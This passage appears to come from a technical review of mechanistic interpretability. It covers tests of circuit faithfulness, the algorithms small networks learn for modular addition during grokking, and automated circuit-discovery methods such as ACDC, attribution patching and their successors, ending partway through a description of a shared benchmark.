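- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The team allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
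- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's score on a prompt should no longer be related to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. The team set the bar at 90% of such random edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a program, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. Among these, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

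| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| Proportion of a token (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| Indirect object identification | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

These tests are strict, but the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. For equivalence and independence, passing means only that the test found no significant difference or relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

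The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The team could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit has some use, because a useful head can still have unnecessary connections.

Easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed this knockout test when the random circuits could come from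 anywhere in the model.

The knock-out results also depended on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, knocking out the whole model did less damage on the indirect object and greater-than tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

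## From 2023: Grokking and the algorithm for modular addition

The two compiled transformers passed every test that Shi and colleagues set, but researchers already knew which algorithms those networks ran. They don't know a trained network's algorithm in advance, but if the task is small enough, they can compare a proposed algorithm with the network on every possible input. Addition modulo a prime has become the standard task for this, partly because small networks learn it in a strange way.

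### Generalising long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to fill in the missing entries of tables such as a multiplication table. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. In one run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96). It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get almost everything right.

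They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. When a network trained on 25% to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

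Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped more than any other change to training they tried, and needed less than half as much data as most of them. But the division run used no weight decay, which has been difficult to reconcile with later explanations.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and was trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

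The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
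3. The output weights score each possible answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these scores over a few frequencies, so the logit for c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score at every frequency.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 8 − 7 = 1. With k = 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. That puts 3 at 154.3 degrees, where the cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43, and 5 at 257.1 degrees, where they are −0.22 and −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The scores are:

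| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly. Modulo 113, with k = 1, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so summing the scores from a few frequencies widens the gap.

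### The evidence for the algorithm

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding weights and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, whereas random weights would have spread over all 56. Later parts of the network used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The output weights had the same structure. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the matrix that converts neuron activations to logits. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

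Ablation showed that the network depended on these waves. Deleting any key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the remaining components were slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

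### Two progress measures and three phases

Using the frequencies they had found in the finished network, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, both of which change steadily before test performance jumps:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It shows how well the new algorithm would do alone.
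- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network would do without the new algorithm, mainly by memorising.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
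| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely move, but the network gradually switches to the new algorithm, even for examples it has already memorised. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly in this phase, then sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. Test performance jumps only during cleanup, after the circuit has formed.

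These measures explain the jump in hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok, and they called for measures that don't depend on the task. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which describes the loss surface around the current weights.

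### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the "clock" because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. They found a different algorithm, the "pizza", in transformers that had to give every token the same attention.

A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example with k = 1, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies inside the circle at 206 degrees. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 26 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 51 degrees, the position of 1. An MLP can do the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is:

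|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the distance is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 at the three frequencies. At k = 2 the two points are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre and the signal is weak. The network needs other frequencies to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in a pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they left three. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75%.

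Gradually restoring normal attention produced a sharp transition from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only at higher levels of attention. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers. Reverse-engineering one network therefore doesn't show how a slightly different network will solve the same task.

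Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step only by running the MLP on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the neurons do it. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, and its output weights follow a wave with almost exactly twice that phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

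∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under this curve.

The clock and pizza algorithms may also be versions of a single algorithm. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claim that transformers and plain MLPs both carry out a more abstract procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. If so, the number of distinct algorithms depends on how detailed the description is.

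### The dispute over group operations

Modular addition is a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, where two shuffles are combined by doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on several groups and proposed a single algorithm for all of them. The algorithm gives each member a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices has the same result as combining the two members. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal to get a score, which is highest for the right answer.

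For shuffles of five cards, the scores from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's logits. Networks trained from different random starts learned different families in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, apart from the simplest case of multiplying by 1 or −1. In their account, neurons test for simple facts, such as whether two shuffles together move the first card to fifth place. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place *a*, and the second moves the card in place *b* to fifth. The first card ends up fifth only if *a* and *b* are the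 same place. One input to the neuron is a number for place *a* and the other is minus the number for place *b*, so the inputs cancel when the places match. The set of all shuffles that send the first card to fifth place is an example of a coset, and enough tests of this kind identify a shuffle uniquely.

Both accounts predict the observed logits, because the number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the diagonal sums. Stander and colleagues therefore looked for an intervention that would distinguish the two accounts. In theirs, it matters whether a neuron's input is zero, but not whether it is positive or negative. ReLU should therefore hurt performance, because it also outputs zero for negative inputs. Replacing it with the absolute value in the trained networks left accuracy at 100% and made the average loss about five million times smaller, an improvement that the matrix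 account gives no reason to expect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices are relevant, but they act by rearranging a small, fixed set of learned vectors. For shuffles of four cards, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's weights come from pairs of vectors in the set, which explains why its activations take only a few distinct values, as the coset account requires.

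### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the three explanations by trying to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. In a compact proof, a program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach even if the explanation is wrong. The program could find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but this is slow. Always returning 0% would be fast but useless. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a high accuracy with less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

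The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that real weights differ from the idealised ones by small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these worst cases compound.

For shuffles of five cards, Wu and colleagues' program ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, though the program's weaker results on the other 55% suggest that the new one may be too.

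For pizza networks, Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the MLP's error. The computation needed for the bound grows with the number of neurons plus p, while the computation needed to check every pair of inputs grows with p². With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs, so in practice the bound reduces computation only slightly. But it confirms that the integral describes how the neurons work together, which running the network on every input would not show.

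### Why the jump comes late

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits under weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + ½ × α × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower the prediction loss by making its logits larger, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn, the network memorises first and then gradually switches to the generalising circuit.

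Whether memorising or the general algorithm is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose memorising requires one unit of squared weight for each training example, and the general algorithm requires 1,000 units for any number of examples. Memorising then requires less squared weight below 1,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training networks on random labels, which they could only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but generalising networks did not.

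The theory also predicted that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this "ungrokking" before, but it did happen in experiments. Test accuracy fell sharply at a dataset size that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs jumped late in training to a middling accuracy.

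Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give a different reason for the delay. If a network can fit its training data by changing its weights only slightly, its output stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights w₀:

output(w) ≈ output(w₀) + (gradient at w₀) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the network combines the features it started with and learns no new ones. If those features are poorly suited to the task, it fits the training examples without generalising. It enters the "rich" regime only later, when the features themselves change and test loss falls.

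To control this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 with no weight decay. It grokked while the overall size of its weights increased, so a preference for small weights can't be the general cause.

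Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for training without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, though more weakly. They also leave open why the generalising circuit develops slowly. Lazy training could explain this, but it doesn't by itself explain ungrokking, in which a network loses good features it has already learned. The two accounts therefore fit together fairly well. Slow feature learning would cause the delay, and efficiency would determine which solution weight decay eventually favours.

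*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes this combination mathematically. Training first moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay triggers or speeds up the drift. However, the causal role of weight size is still disputed, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls it unclear.

Rounding errors may explain some of the conflicting evidence about whether grokking requires regularisation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without some form of regularisation, but the division network in the original paper did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, without regularisation, limited-precision arithmetic can make the softmax calculation fail and prevent grokking. A more stable version of the calculation fixes this, so a run that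 never groks without weight decay is weak evidence that weight decay is essential.

### Why training finds Fourier features

None of this explains why gradient descent arrives at sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) points out that an algorithm's existence doesn't mean training must find it, and that starting an analysis by writing the weights as waves assumes part of the answer. The paper starts from statistics of the training data, identifies which ones enter the largest terms of the gradient, and uses those terms to explain why a few frequencies come to dominate. Its analysis covers a two-layer network trained with some labels randomly corrupted.

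*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026) follows a simple network through the whole of training. Frequencies compete within each neuron, but the data missing from the training set disturbs this competition, and the network at first memorises. Two stages of generalisation follow, in which weight decay removes the remaining noise and refines the features into a few clean frequencies.

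Some of the structure may be present very early. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) examined MLPs trained on labels so noisy that the networks got only 0.40% of answers right. Correct addition requires the output phase to equal the sum of the two input phases, and the phases of the networks' weights still mostly followed this rule. Idealised networks built from those phases were 95.8% accurate. The paper's conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there is a little too strong, because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves and took only the phases from the trained network. But the phases must have contained most of the information needed.

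### What modular addition can't show about language models

Grokking requires a gap between training and test performance, which closes when there is enough data. A language model that sees most of its training text only once has little chance to memorise first and generalise later, so its abrupt changes, such as the appearance of induction heads, may have other causes. Varma and colleagues add that modular addition has one group of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and one group of efficient circuits that are learned slowly, with nothing in between. Language modelling needs many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. One circuit can therefore replace another without a visible jump in performance.

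A late jump also doesn't prove that a circuit has formed. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, but researchers would have to find a circuit in those networks before they could study it.

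Researchers also knew which mathematics to look for in these toy networks, yet they sometimes chose the wrong kind. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found waves at every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) showed that the waves appeared at every frequency because the earlier work had used the Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶, or 1. Relabelling each number by its exponent showed that the network's weights used only a few frequencies and that its algorithm was the one for addition. Group theory supplied the right relabelling, but there is no comparable theory of English for finding the one a language model uses.

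## From 2023: Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit by hand, working back from the output and patching one class of heads at a time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, which is too many to check by hand for every new behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to do the search, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), and described it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers still have to choose the prompts, the measure and the parts of the network before the search, and work out what each part does afterwards.

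### ACDC: one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the whole computation graph and removes edges, working back from the output:

1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the next node and pick one of the edges into it.
3. Replace the activation on that edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, and run the model. Edges removed earlier also carry their corrupted values.
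4. Measure how far the output is from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every edge into the node, then move on to the next node.

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives each token probability p and the cut-down model gives it q, the divergence is:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p/q)

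The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and cutting the first edge changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.09. With a threshold of 0.0575, which Conmy and colleagues used for one run on the indirect object task, ACDC would keep the edge. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so small increases in divergence from many cuts can still add up.

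On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On 50 indirect object sentences, ACDC kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. That run treated each head as a single unit and took 8 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

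None of the nine heads was a negative name mover. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 added the negative name movers, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name movers. Removing a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score, so ACDC discards it.

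ACDC also finds only one input of an OR gate. It removes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the result depends on the order of the search.

The results also depend on the metric and on the values given to removed edges. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC on how well it separated edges in published circuits from all other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect object task, it scored 0.87 with KL divergence as the metric and 0.59 with the logit difference. On a compiled transformer that reverses lists, it scored 1 when removed edges were set to zero, but 0.20 when they were set to corrupted activations.

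Published circuits are also an imperfect standard for judging searches, because a search can closely match a published circuit that doesn't explain the behaviour. The docstring circuit that earlier researchers proposed has 37 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction. With everything else patched, its average logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured the wrong answer.

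### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges, and this version became known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

Let e be the activation on an edge and L(e) the output measure with everything else unchanged. Close to the clean value, the curve of L is almost the same as its tangent line:

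L(corrupted e) ≈ L(clean e) + (corrupted e − clean e) · (gradient of L at clean e)

Moving L(clean e) to the other side gives the estimated effect of patching, which is the attribution score:

attribution score = (corrupted e − clean e) · (gradient of L at clean e)

Running the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt gives every difference in activation. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, then gives the gradient at each node's input. That input is the sum of the outputs of all the nodes that feed it, so the gradient is the same for every incoming edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every edge in the graph, and the circuit is the set of edges with the largest absolute scores.

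Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect object, docstring and greater-than tasks. EAP recovered the published circuits better on two of the three, even though it only approximates the effects that ACDC measures directly. The approximation is poor, with attribution scores explaining only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on the docstring task. For the edges with the most exaggerated scores, the true effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, while EAP's linear estimate kept growing. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

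### When the gradient is zero

The tangent line can also miss an effect completely. For example, the function min(x, 1) equals x when x is below 1 and equals 1 otherwise. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching changes the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the function is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0 and the attribution score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* fixes this with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the half of the path below 1 and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½ and the score is (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is correct.

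In practice, the method samples a few points instead of the whole path. The researchers used five, which here would be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of these points, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −0.8. EAP-IG blends the vectors for the input tokens, not the activation on each edge, so in a deep network an activation may not move in a straight line between its two values. In that case, even the average over the whole path is only an estimate.

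Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero everywhere and EAP gives every edge a score of 0. Blended inputs produce a different output, so the gradient is no longer zero.

The researchers tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and at least 85% faithfulness. The gap between EAP-IG and EAP was widest on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. After the researchers removed these disconnected heads, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges.

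On the indirect object task, by contrast, EAP-IG was no better than EAP when both used the logit difference. Both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by patching every edge soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they correlated better with those effects and agreed better with them on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most in a small circuit.

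### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for important parts that attribution patching overlooks. If a part scores too high, researchers can discard it after patching the top-ranked parts properly, but they never check a part that scores too low. Checking every part is infeasible in a large model, because even on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations.

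One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 10. The first token receives 0.99995 of the attention, where the softmax curve is almost flat. If a patched query removes the difference, the first token's attention falls to 0.5, but the fall estimated from the gradient is about 0.0005. The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

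The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 on the output and an effect of −9 through later layers, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer carries much of the indirect effect, the two effects no longer nearly cancel.

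They tested these changes on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Recalculating the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention heads. The extra backward passes corrected the scores of a few neurons that had been badly underrated, but helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depended on the prompt. They also patched random groups of the remaining parts to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any part the method had missed.

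### Learning which edges to keep

Even perfect scores for single edges can't show how edges behave together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge an adjustable gate z between 0 and 1:

activation on the edge = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

Gradient descent adjusts all the gates at once while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss combines the divergence from the full model's output with a penalty for keeping edges. At the end, each gate becomes 0 or 1. Because training measures all the cuts together, it can correct for interactions that separate scores miss. On standard tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were as faithful as those from earlier methods with fewer than half as many edges. The team also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

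But like ACDC, a learned mask tends to drop backups, because the penalty discourages keeping redundant edges. Training the mask also takes many backward passes and one gate for every possible edge.

### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. One rule replaces a function's slope with its output divided by its input. For min(x, 1) at a clean value of 2, this gives ½ instead of 0, so the score for a corrupted value of 0 is −1, which matches the true effect. The rule can still be wrong, as with a corrupted value of 1, where the score is −½ but the true effect is 0.

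RelP uses two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores for the MLP layers had a correlation of 0.956 with the true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

### Token positions

Most of these searches treat a head as one node for the whole prompt, which can hide what it does. In the docstring circuit, one head does different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's output can't reveal this. Adding scores over positions can also hide a head altogether. If patching it changes the logit difference by 2 at one position and by −2 at another, its total score is 0.

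Separating the positions is simple when every prompt has the same layout, but harder when layouts vary, because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans such as "first name" or "second clause". An extended version of EAP then scores edges within and between spans, so an edge might run from a head at the second name to a head at the end of the sentence. A language model can write the schema and apply it. The resulting circuits were more faithful for their size than those that ignored position.

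### Searching without corrupted prompts

All the methods described so far need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP also needs the two prompts to have the same number of tokens. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that making these pairs is the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit searches to a few standard tasks. Two approaches from 2026 don't need such pairs.

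CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, runs the model on ordinary prompts and records its activations. It then uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. For component j, it chooses weights a to minimise:

sum over prompts of (activation of j − sum over earlier i of aᵢ × activation of i)² + λ × sum of |aᵢ|

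The last term is the lasso penalty, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight becomes an edge. The method needs no backward pass. It uses only earlier components to predict later ones, so the graph has no loops.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 small transformers with known circuits. An error is an edge that the method missed or wrongly included.

| Method | Average errors | Average time |
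|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and took a third of the time. The team left out RelP, saying it takes as long as EAP-IG. But RelP needs only as many passes as EAP, so CircuitLasso is probably closer to twice as fast as RelP. The team did not compare CircuitLasso with learned masks.

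A bigger concern is that regression finds correlations. One component may predict another without influencing it if both respond to something earlier that the regression leaves out. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur together in the training text. They describe the output as a map of the strongest dependencies and warn against reading the weights as causal effects. A researcher could use the map to choose which edges to patch.

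Spectral Circuit Analysis, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. The idea is that gradients for different wordings of one prompt should share whatever the task requires and differ in the rest. The method has three steps:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, average the gradients of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights.
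2. In each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the gradients' size. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of it.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its layer point the same way.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and better on some tasks. On the indirect object task, the ten highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and EAP-IG did equally well. Ranking heads by gradient size alone worked much less well, so the shared directions seem to carry useful information.

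The method ranks parts but doesn't identify the edges between them, so its output is not a full circuit. Zhang and colleagues still needed corrupted prompts to test the rankings, and the loss on each task still compares a right answer with a wrong one. Paraphrases also don't solve the zero-gradient problem, because a part that is saturated on every wording has a gradient close to zero on all of them.

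### A shared benchmark

Comparing these methods is difficult when every paper chooses its own tasks and tests. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, provides a common set. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and science questions from ARC, a school-level test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and a small transformer whose circuit is known.

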